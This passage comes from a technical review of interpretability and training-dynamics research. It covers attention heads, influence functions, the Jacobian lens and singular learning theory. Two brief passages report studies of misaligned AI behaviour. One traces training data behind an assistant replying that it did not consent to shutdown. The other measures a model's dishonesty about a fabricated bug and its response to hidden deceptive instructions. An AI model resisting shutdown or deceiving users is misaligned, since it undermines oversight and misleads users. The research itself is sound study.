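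Ablations give some support to the idea of stages. One first-layer head mattered far more than any other, and removing any whole layer increased the error more than tenfold. These interventions show that a component is needed, but they don't show that it performs the role assigned to it. In the pairing task, the outputs that remain possible are also those that have not yet appeared as outputs, so it is unclear which earlier positions could hold the keys of the remaining hypotheses.

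### The same measurements in larger models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for the same geometry in nine language models with up to 16 billion parameters. They predicted that the last layer's value vectors would lie closer to a line when the prompts came from a single subject. For Llama 3.2 1B, the share of variance in the first two principal components rose from 51 per cent on mixed prompts to 74 per cent on mathematics. For Phi-2 it rose only from 61 to 64 per cent, and for Pythia 410M it was already near 100 per cent on mixed prompts. Mathematical prompts have a narrower vocabulary, which could produce some of the rise. The paper again gives conflicting figures, with Pythia's first component explaining 80 per cent of the variance on mixed prompts in one passage and 12 to 25 per cent in another.

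A more direct test gave models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. In four of the five models tested, the position along the main axis correlated with the exact entropy at about 0.65 to 0.80. With shuffled labels, this position changed little, so prompt length can't fully explain the correlation. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, the correlation was only 0.03. The models' entropy errors ranged from 0.23 to 0.59 bits, much larger than those of the small transformers.

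Agarwal and colleagues then removed the entropy axis from five layers of Pythia 410M. The correlation between the axis and the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of its uncertainty changed by less than 1 per cent. They conclude that the axis reflects the inference but does not perform it. Similarly, the clear circle of months in Llama's activations turned out not to be necessary for the computation it seemed to describe.

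The evidence on keys is weaker still. This paper measures the angles between the columns of each head's key matrix, where each column corresponds to a single key coordinate. A change of coordinates can alter these angles, although rotary encoding restricts which changes are possible. For Pythia 410M, the formula for random columns gives 0.025, while the measured values were 0.11 to 0.13, so the columns were further from perpendicular than random columns would be. The paper reports an improvement because it also uses other baselines, including untrained models, where the values were 0.35 to 0.45.

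The larger-model paper therefore supports the claim that the last-layer values of many models contain a readable measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't establish that these models reach their predictions through the three stages proposed for the small transformers.

### Attention weights and shared work

Barez and colleagues trace the dispute over whether attention weights can explain a model back to 2019. The formula for a head's output shows why the weights alone are not enough. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1. If C maps the first token to zero, the head's entire output comes from the second. If C maps both tokens to the same vector, the weights make no difference.

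Similarly, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) shows that during training, the effect of a small change in an attention weight on the loss depends on the value vector that weight multiplies. An experimenter can separate the effects of a head's attention weights and values by holding one fixed while changing the other. But later layers may not use what the head writes, so the experimenter has to measure the model's output.

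Heads can also divide a function between them. If two heads in a layer have the same query-key form, they have the same attention weights a_j, and together they write

Σ a_j C₁ y_j + Σ a_j C₂ y_j = Σ a_j (C₁ + C₂) y_j

The model's output depends only on the sum C₁ + C₂. One head could do all the copying or each could do half, and the output would be the same for every input. This is why Tran and colleagues' theorem has to exclude this case. Ablating the heads one at a time would make both look moderately important if they shared the copying equally, but would make only one look important if it did all the copying.

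Trained heads are unlikely to match exactly, but they can be similar enough to cause the same problem. In the small transformers, many of the later heads were partly redundant, and the weight components that Braun and colleagues linked to recent tokens spanned several heads. One head can also perform several functions, because its query-key form is a sum of terms that can respond to different kinds of token. The unit that performs a function may therefore be a part of B and C within one head, or a sum of such parts across several heads.

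## The geometry of gradients

Many small gradient steps produce all of a model's weights, including those that make up a trained head's query-key form and output-value map. Simon and colleagues compare gradients to the fields that transmit forces in physics, because the data and the objective move the weights through gradients.

Researchers use two kinds of gradient. A gradient with respect to the weights shows how training changes the model. A gradient with respect to the inputs or activations shows what the output is sensitive to when the weights are fixed. The trained two-weight model outputs 0.8x₁ + 1.1x₂. At the input (1, 2), the gradient of this output is (1, 2) with respect to the weights and (0.8, 1.1) with respect to the input.

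### When learning one example helps another

A training step on example A changes the weights by −η g_A, where g_A is the gradient of A's loss and η is the learning rate. To first order, the loss on another example B then changes by

−η g_A · g_B

If the inner product is positive, learning A helps B, and if it is negative, learning A hurts B.

The two-weight model starts with weights (0.5, 0.5). Its gradient is (−3, −6) on the first example, which has input (1, 2) and target 3. On a second example, with input (1, 0) and target 1, the gradient is (−1, 0), so the inner product of the two gradients is 3. With a learning rate of 0.05, the formula predicts that a step on the first example lowers the second's loss by 0.15, and the actual fall is 0.13. On a third example, with input (1, −1) and target 1, the gradient is (−2, 2), and its inner product with the first gradient is −6. The formula predicts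 that the same step raises the third example's loss by 0.30, and the actual rise is 0.32.

These inner products depend on the units of the weights. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an inner product of zero, but if we write the second weight as twice a new weight, they become (1, 2) and (1, −2), with an inner product of −3. Gradient descent itself behaves differently after such a change. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the plain inner product isn't accurate even for a single Adam step.

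*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes how methods such as TracIn and LESS score training examples by this kind of gradient similarity. These methods take little compute because they don't account for how the rest of the data responds once the weights have moved.

### Influence functions

An influence function takes that response into account. Let J be the average loss over the training data, and let the weights w minimise it. If example m gets a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves to a point where

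∇J + ε g_m = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H (dw/dε) + g_m = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It records how the gradient changes as the weights move. Therefore

dw/dε = −H⁻¹ g_m

and the loss of another example q changes at the rate −g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_m. Adding one more copy of m to a dataset of N examples corresponds to ε = 1/N.

Suppose two of the training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The gradients' inner product is zero, which suggests that learning one example has no effect on the other. But H⁻¹ has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so upweighting the first example moves the minimum in the direction (−2/3, 1/3). The first example's loss falls at rate 2/3, and the second's rises at rate 1/3. This happens because the off-diagonal entries of H couple the two model weights. When the first weight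 falls, the loss on the rest of the data is minimised at a higher second weight, which raises the second example's loss.

### Approximating the curvature

This formula is hard to apply to large models. The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and its inverse may not exist. For the two-weight model and its single example, H has rows (2, 4) and (4, 8), and its determinant is zero because a whole line of weights fits the example equally well. Large networks also usually stop training before they reach the minimum that the formula assumes.

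Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, dealt with the second problem by replacing H with an approximation that never has negative curvature and adding a small constant λ to its diagonal. The resulting matrix always has an inverse, but using it only estimates how the weights would change if an example counted more in the training loss while a penalty kept the weights and the model's outputs close to their current values.

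To shrink the curvature matrix, they used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats the layers as independent. Within each layer, it first assumes that the inputs are independent of the gradients at the outputs, so two small matrices can replace one large one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 1 million and 16 million. EK-FAC then keeps the principal directions (eigenvectors) of the small matrices and remeasures the curvature along each one using actual gradients.

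Grosse and colleagues applied this to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they searched for training sequences that made an AI assistant more likely to reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top sequences included a scene from a novel about a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Influence was spread over many sequences, which suggests that the model was not repeating a few memorised passages. Unexpectedly, a training sequence had much influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the reply.

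They computed influence only through the feed-forward weights and could search only a fraction of the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also had to use a sample, of 5 million documents, for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as a much slower iterative method. But they measured accuracy against the narrower question, and did not test how well its answer matches real training. They expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, which is what someone studying a circuit's origin wants to explain.

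Retraining models on different subsets of the data tests influence estimates directly. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 GPT-2 models, each trained on a random half of the blocks in a small text dataset. Adding up the estimated influences of a model's training blocks gives a prediction of its loss on a test passage. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the models' ranking by predicted loss and their ranking by actual loss.

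Tests of gradient-based data attribution have given mixed results. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports a comparison in which EK-FAC gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation, while plain gradient similarity was faster but much less accurate. Restricting EK-FAC to the feed-forward weights lowered its accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52. Other tests measure whether a method can find the documents that support a fact. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a standard keyword search called BM25 outperforms gradient-based methods on some of these benchmarks and does worse on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data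 in language models.

Even an accurate score may be hard to interpret. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training example can score highly because it and the query share a feature that merely correlates with the property of interest. For instance, a document about French cooking might influence an answer in French through its language rather than its subject.

The measured quantity can be a property of an internal component, not just a loss or an output. Mechanistic data attribution, for example, traces interpretable units back to training data.

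### How training changes attention scores

For a single attention head, we can write the gradient of the loss exactly. Let a_j be the attention weight on token j and v_j its value vector, so the head's output is the sum of a_j v_j. Let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to this output. The loss then changes with each attention weight at the rate

b_j = u · v_j

which measures how far the value vector points in the direction that increases the loss. A negative b_j means that attending more to token j would help.

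Attention weights can't change one at a time, because they must sum to one. Raising the score s_k increases a_k at the rate a_k(1 − a_k) and reduces every other weight a_j at the rate a_j a_k. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

∂L/∂s_k = a_k (b_k − Σ a_j b_j)

The gradient for a score is therefore the attention weight times the difference between that token's b and the weighted average of b over all tokens. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and invented values for b, it works out as follows:

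| Token | Attention weight | b | b minus average | Score gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −2 | −1.58 | −0.14 |

Gradient descent lowers the first score and raises the other two. The third token would help most, but its score rises no faster than the second's because it gets so little attention. With an attention weight of 0.001, its score would have almost no gradient. The tokens a head attends to early in training can therefore affect what it learns later.

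In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (December 2025), Agarwal and colleagues combine this formula with the gradient for the values. A value vector moves against the error signals of the positions that attend to it, in proportion to how much each one attends. This creates a feedback loop in which a helpful value receives more attention, which makes it adapt further to the positions using it. Agarwal and colleagues compare the process to expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. They describe this as an analogy and don't derive an objective that the procedure would be guaranteed to improve.

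The analogy also suggests why attention patterns can settle before the values do. Once all the attended values have the same b, the score gradients vanish, but the values keep changing while any error remains. This fits what the researchers observed late in the training of their small transformers. The feedback loop is cleanest when each value can move independently, but in a real head all the values come from one shared matrix, so an update that helps one token also moves the values of similar tokens.

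Agarwal and colleagues tested the account only on single heads in one-layer models, without a residual stream or layer normalisation. In the first test, with five random inputs and random targets, attention became more concentrated and the loss fell over about 100 steps. The second test used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol repeats with probability 0.3. There, an "EM-like" version of gradient descent took 430 steps to reach the loss that ordinary gradient descent ended with after 1,000.

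However, the EM-like version makes the same simultaneous updates as the ordinary version, with a learning rate ten times higher for the values, rather than alternating between two steps. The experiment didn't test a higher learning rate for all the weights. The ordinary version had also learned very little. Its predictions had an average entropy of 2.077, compared with 2.079 for giving all eight symbols equal probability. So the experiment shows that a higher learning rate for the values helped on this task, but it gives little evidence about whether the feedback loop builds the structures found in larger transformers. The formula itself is a standard calculation and doesn't depend on these experiments.

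### Sensitivity to the input

Gradients with respect to the input can also be related to the weights. For a network with output f(x), take the gradient of f at each input, multiply every pair of its entries to get a matrix, and average the matrices over the data:

G = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

This is the average gradient outer product. It is large along directions in which a small change to the input changes the output a lot. The neural feature ansatz, proposed by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, states that after training

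W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to G^α

for some power α, where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix. The left-hand side measures how strongly the first layer responds to each input direction. In other words, the first layer amplifies the directions that matter to the output. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports correlations above 0.97 between the two sides on four tasks with photographs of faces.

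A two-layer linear network, f(x) = aᵀWx, shows where such a relation can come from. Its gradient is Wᵀa at every input, so G = WᵀaaᵀW. Training with very small steps never changes the difference WWᵀ − aaᵀ. If the two layers start out balanced, with WWᵀ = aaᵀ, they stay balanced, and

G = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)W = (WᵀW)²

The ansatz therefore holds with α = ½. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the proof to linear networks with L layers, where α = 1/L. They also prove that weight decay eventually brings an unbalanced network to the same relation. But they give examples of networks with nonlinear activations that fit their data arbitrarily well and still violate the ansatz. In practice the match is usually close but not perfect, and *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that it depends on the initialisation, architecture, data and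 training procedure.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) offers an alternative that also covers nonlinear networks. When training with weight decay has fully converged, the push from the loss on a weight matrix W exactly cancels the pull towards zero. If h is the layer's input, δ the gradient of the loss with respect to Wh, and λ the strength of weight decay, this means

λW = −average of δhᵀ

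Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives λWᵀW = −average of (Wᵀδ)hᵀ, where Wᵀδ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. The relation is exact only at convergence, which large language models usually don't reach.

Both relations describe a network during or after training, so they don't by themselves show that sensitivity to the input causes features to form. Using G to train a model with no neurons gives better evidence. A kernel machine, for example, predicts from the similarity between inputs. After fitting one, we can compute G, use it to change the measure of similarity, and fit the machine again, repeating these steps. *Emergence in non-neural models* applied this method to modular arithmetic, and the kernel machine learned the task. G can therefore be enough to learn useful features, at least in some cases.

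G still can't identify an algorithm. If x₁ and x₂ are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability and f = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁) and G is the identity matrix. This tells us that both inputs matter equally, but not that f multiplies them.

### Averaged derivatives in a language model

In that example, the average of the gradients themselves is zero, because increasing x₁ raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses this kind of cancellation. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged these derivatives over 1,000 prompts. Effects that depend on the particular prompt tend to cancel, leaving the general tendency of an activation to make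 the model say certain words. Multiplying the average by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per vocabulary item. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives.

They used derivatives only to find the directions, then tested those directions with much larger changes to the activations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's amounts along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

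Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the "8" direction, both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, and split each into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent when they swapped the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from changing the relevant lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell to 6 per cent. Part of this contrast is expected, because they chose the lens directions for their effect on output words. The contrast is more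 informative for concepts like "spider", which the model never says, than for tests in which the model simply names a concept.

The lens misses some computations entirely. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, no character counts appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. The same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when the researchers asked for the count directly. In an older Claude model, editing the curve for the character count did move line breaks. A representation can therefore control behaviour without lying along the directions that the average derivative identifies. Similarly, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish.

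The researchers compare the lens directions to the global workspace, a theory of how the brain makes some information widely available, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their account also led to an experiment in which they trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether it admitted fabricating a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but left the original model's score at 0.25. On a second test, which involved hidden instructions to deceive users, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement. The researchers correctly predicted how training would change the model's internals, but the experiment covered only a short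 period of additional training and did not address how the directions originated.

### Local derivatives and long training runs

The main objection to explaining training with gradients is that they describe small changes around one set of weights, while training moves the weights a long way. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and has to learn that an input of 1 gives 1. The gradient of the squared error is

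2(w₁w₂ − 1) × (w₂, w₁)

so each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Starting at (0.1, 0.1) with a learning rate of 0.05, the loss falls from 0.980 to 0.976 in the first step. At that rate it would take more than 220 steps to get below 0.05, but it takes 30, because each weight speeds up the growth of the other. Starting at (0, 0), the gradient is zero and the model never learns. Circuits with parts that are useful only together may develop in a similar way, and gradients from early in training would then underestimate how fast they form.

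Early gradients can be informative. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, for one family of simple networks and data, some neurons represent good features with high probability after one gradient step.

Influence functions have the opposite problem, since they usually describe the end of training. An example that helped a circuit form early on may have little influence near the final weights. One remedy is to differentiate through the training run and add up an example's effect at every step. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses such a method, which is exact for small changes in an example's weight if training is smooth enough. The effect of a large change to the data could still differ from what the scores predict. The scores also apply only to a specified stretch of a particular run, and the ranking of training data may change with another random seed.

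## How internal structure responds to changes in the data

Influence functions estimate how a change in the data would move one particular set of weights. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, considers all the weight settings around a solution together. It starts from the fact that many settings give the same function. For example, a model that multiplies its input by w₁w₂ behaves identically with weights (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25). In a Bayesian analysis, which spreads probability over all possible weights, the probability of a solution depends on both its loss and the volume of nearby weights that do almost as well.

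Simon and colleagues hope for a mechanics of learning, and they think this theory has the same goal but uses different tools. Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that applies the theory to interpretability, have used it to measure how a network's parts respond to changes in the data, and then to choose data to produce a particular structure.

### The volume of good solutions

Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. For small ε, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

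V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance shrinks, so the data constrain the weights less.

If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Both losses are zero at w = 0, but with a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the second interval is ten times as long as the first (0.2 compared with 0.02).

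When the data determine all *d* weights of a model, λ is *d*/2. The model that multiplies by w₁w₂ has two weights, but its good solutions form a thin strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is only 1/2.

After seeing *n* examples, a Bayesian multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by e^(−nL), where L is its average loss. Only settings within about 1/n of the minimum loss keep much of their probability, so the total probability around a solution with zero loss is roughly proportional to V(1/n), or n^(−λ). The odds of the w⁴ solution against the w² solution are therefore about

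n^(1/2 − 1/4) = n^(1/4)

With a million examples, this is about 32 to 1, ignoring constant factors.

As the amount of data grows, differences in loss come to matter more than differences in λ, because loss is multiplied by *n* and λ only by the logarithm of *n*. An extra loss of 0.0000035 per example would cancel the 32-to-1 advantage. If one solution's loss is higher by 0.001 but its λ is lower by 10, the Bayesian odds favour it up to about 117,000 examples and favour the other solution after that. Researchers in this field hope to explain the stages of training as switches like this from one solution to another.

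Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a large network, so researchers sample weights near the trained ones and use

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained weights)

where β controls how far the samples spread. For losses of w² and w⁴, ideal samples have average losses of 1/(2nβ) and 1/(4nβ), so the formula gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small gradient steps, adds random noise to each, and pulls the weights back towards their trained values.

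### Measuring the response of a component

Changing the data changes the loss at every weight setting and makes some settings more probable. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use this to define the susceptibility of a network component, such as an attention head. They measure the rise in loss, φ, when only that component's weights vary. The average of φ over the sampled weights, multiplied by nβ, estimates the component's own λ.

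They then mix a small fraction h of new text into the original data. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ. It can be computed from samples for the original data alone:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original data, and Cov is the covariance over the sampled weights. The formula holds because adding a little new text lowers each weight setting's probability, relative to the average, in proportion to nβhΔL. If settings with a high φ also do relatively well on the new text, the average of φ rises.

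Suppose three equally probable versions of a head have φ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and ΔL values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The covariance is −0.0067, so the susceptibility is 0.0067. Adding the new text favours the third version, which raises the average φ. The Bayesian influence function is the special case in which φ is the loss on a test example.

A response matrix collects the susceptibilities of several components to several changes in the data. Here is an invented one:

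| | More code | More legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 1 |
| Head B | 1 | 3 |

Adding equal amounts of code and legal text moves both heads equally. Adding code while removing the same amount of legal text moves them in opposite directions, half as strongly. A singular value decomposition finds such pairs of data pattern and model response. The singular values, which measure the strength of each response, are 4 and 2 here.

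### Finding known circuits in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads, and no feed-forward blocks. It was trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They measured how each head responded to more than a dozen kinds of text, including computer code, court opinions, patents and mathematics problems. For a finer analysis, they sampled 20,000 tokens from each kind of text and calculated how each head would respond if a single token in its context got more weight.

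In each of the two layers, analysed separately, the largest component was nearly the same for every head. It mostly separated word endings from spaces and the starts of words, and accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second.

The second component accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads. This circuit predicts B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. An earlier study had used ablations to identify five heads in the circuit: three in the first layer that track the current and previous tokens, and two induction heads in the second layer that use this information to continue the repeated sequence. All five had positive values on this component, and the other eleven heads had negative ones. In the data, the component separated repeated sequences from word endings. The same split between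 the circuit and the other heads appeared in three more models trained from different seeds.

The third component corresponded less clearly to bracket matching. Ablation had identified three of its five positive heads as bracket-matching heads, but the role of another was unclear.

Recovering the induction circuit in four models is good evidence that the response matrix contains information about circuits. But the researchers already knew which heads to look for. Without that knowledge, they would have found a split between heads and a contrast between kinds of token, but would still have had to work out what the heads compute. The split also depends partly on the analysis, because rescaling the values for each head makes it clearer.

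The sign of a susceptibility is also hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues say that a head "expresses" a token if changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make that token less likely, and "suppresses" it if those changes make the token more likely. But susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the effect of ablating a head in the cases they plotted, and no simple relation to the head's direct effect on the output scores. They take the weak correlation with ablation as a sign that susceptibilities add new information. It also means we can't assume "suppression" in this sense predicts the effect of removing the head.

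### Choosing data to change a circuit

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation. Instead of asking how a change in the data affects the model's structure, they choose a structural change and ask which data would produce it. If χ is the response matrix, dh a list of small changes to the data and dμ the resulting changes in the components, then dμ = χ dh, leaving out a constant factor. The smallest change in the data that achieves a target is

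dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which plays the role of an inverse even when χ isn't square. If the target is out of reach, the formula gives the change that comes closest.

In the invented matrix above, raising head A's measure by 1 and lowering head B's by 1 requires dh = (0.5, −0.5), or half a unit more code and half a unit less legal text. If the rows were (2.1, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.1), the same changes would require dh = (5, −5). When two components respond almost identically, separating them takes a large change in the data. The formula is then less reliable, because it assumes small changes and magnifies errors in the estimated responses.

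Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit, using the same small architecture. They targeted the pattern of heads in the second component. Under the formula, this meant reweighting tokens according to the matching data pattern. They gave the tokens most strongly associated with induction a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss, and trained four models at each setting.

With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed, and the heads' responses to repeated sequences were about a tenth of their usual size. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and attended more strongly to the tokens they should copy. Normally trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Removing the tokens from the loss also changed the heads' responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. On the original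 data, the normally trained model had the lowest loss and the one trained with a weight of 0 had the highest.

The results confirm that this part of the data matters for the circuit, but they are a weak test of the formula. A researcher who knew what induction heads do could have guessed that ignoring repeated sequences would prevent the heads from forming. The experiment compared different weights for the same tokens, but didn't compare these tokens with ones chosen by a simpler rule, such as selecting the second occurrence of every repeated pair.

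Wang and Murfet also changed a model's structure by editing data by hand. In the original model, a plot of the susceptibilities arranged spaces by how many other spaces came before them. Collapsing runs of spaces in the training text broke up this arrangement. Turning half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50 brackets created a similar arrangement for them. These edits support the general idea that patterns in the data shape the model's responses, but Wang and Murfet didn't need the pseudoinverse to make them.

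### Counting brackets or checking their order

In the second main experiment, transformers had to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" isn't. The training data left out incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so an algorithm that checked the nesting and one that only compared the two counts would both classify all of it correctly.

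A model's score on the excluded sequences shows which rule it learned. A model that checks nesting rejects them all and scores 1, while one that compares counts accepts them all and scores 0. On the original data, most models learned to compare counts and some learned to check nesting.

Since both rules have zero training loss, the Bayesian odds depend mainly on their local learning coefficients. Wang and Murfet calculated how 1,024 training examples affected λ in models that had learned each rule, and looked for examples that affected the two differently. They found two recognisable types:

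- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". These should raise λ for the nesting rule and so favour counting.
- "Almost equal" sequences have counts that differ by two, and closing brackets tend to be ahead for much of the sequence, as in "))((((". These should raise λ for the counting rule and so favour nesting.

The researchers generated thousands of new examples of each type, used them to replace some of the incorrect sequences in the training data, and trained 100 models on each version. They also measured λ for 15 of the original models on the new data.

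| Training data | λ for the nesting rule | λ for the counting rule | Average score on excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | rose substantially | hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | fell substantially | fell slightly | 0.497 |

All 100 models learned to count when the training data had more "almost nested" sequences, and more models learned to check nesting when it had more "almost equal" sequences. This result is much stronger than that of the induction experiment, because both rules give the same answers on every example in all three training sets, so the data changed which rule the models learned without ruling out either.

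The theory predicted the direction of both changes, but was wrong about how the second would happen. The "almost equal" sequences were expected to make counting more complex, but instead they made nesting simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes small changes. The changes were large, since the "almost nested" sequences replaced more than a third of the incorrect examples.

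Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve volumes, is that the new examples produced stronger gradients towards one rule early in training. In "almost equal" sequences, closing brackets often outnumber opening ones early in the sequence, which is a strong clue for a model learning to check nesting, while the total counts differ by only two. In "almost nested" sequences, this clue appears only in the last two brackets. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the Bayesian one.

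### Whether training follows the Bayesian odds

The theory describes a Bayesian probability distribution over weights, but gradient descent starts at one point and follows one path. For the theory to explain training, gradient descent has to tend towards the solutions that this distribution favours. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis, not a theorem. They cite some theoretical and empirical support from earlier work by Mingard and colleagues, and regard their own results as further evidence.

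The hypothesis doesn't hold in every case. When the two-weight model starts from (0.5, 0.5) and is trained on its single example, it always ends at (0.8, 1.1). A Bayesian with a uniform prior would instead give equal probability to all the points on the line of perfect solutions.

The results from the original bracket models also fit the predicted odds poorly. With 200,000 training examples and equal losses, a difference of 1 in λ would imply odds of about 200,000 to 1. But training runs on the same data produced both rules, and the average score of 0.31 suggests odds closer to two to one. To give such odds, the difference in λ would have to be less than about 0.1, unless the constant factors the formula omits happened to offset a larger difference. More likely, gradient descent doesn't sample solutions in proportion to their Bayesian probability.

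Patterning needs only a weaker assumption, that changing the data to raise a solution's Bayesian probability also makes training more likely to find it. Both bracket interventions support this. A stricter test would change the data so that λ and early gradients predict different rules, then check which prediction is correct.

### Sampling error

The estimates of λ and susceptibilities depend on the quality of the SGLD samples. Baker and colleagues call this dependence the main limitation of their method, because successive samples are correlated and researchers don't understand well how the sampler's settings affect the results.

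The simple losses from earlier show how much the settings can affect the estimate. For the small language model, both Timaeus papers used nβ = 30 and a pull towards the trained weights of strength 300, which adds a penalty of 150w². With a loss of w², the data contribute only 30w². The formula then gives 0.08 instead of 1/2 for w², and 0.001 instead of 1/4 for w⁴. The estimate for w² is still the higher of the two, as it should be, but both values mostly reflect the pull. The pull has less effect in directions where the loss rises much more steeply.

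A weaker pull lets the samples move too far from the trained model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) found that standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimates reflected only the pull.

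They therefore limited sampling to a region where predictions stay the same, and compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit they had separately identified through interventions in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Across 154 checkpoints, they compared changes in the curvature of the loss around each head or feed-forward block with changes in the effect of ablating it. The median correlation was 0.51, but much of it came from a trend shared by the whole model. An estimate closer to λ, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to individual components but didn't track the growth of components already in the circuit.

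This study tested the geometry around the weights, not susceptibilities, so it doesn't contradict the results on the induction circuit. But it shows that a change in λ doesn't reliably indicate that a particular circuit is growing. It also raises the question of what singular learning theory adds to ordinary measures of curvature, which researchers already used to judge how important a weight is.

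### Larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They expected two tokens to have similar susceptibilities if the tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned to use those reasons. An algorithm found 510 clusters of tokens, including words that start sentences, exponents in mathematical expressions, and commas in lists of email addresses. Many of these clusters remained coherent when the researchers measured them in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are unlikely to be specific to Pythia-14M.

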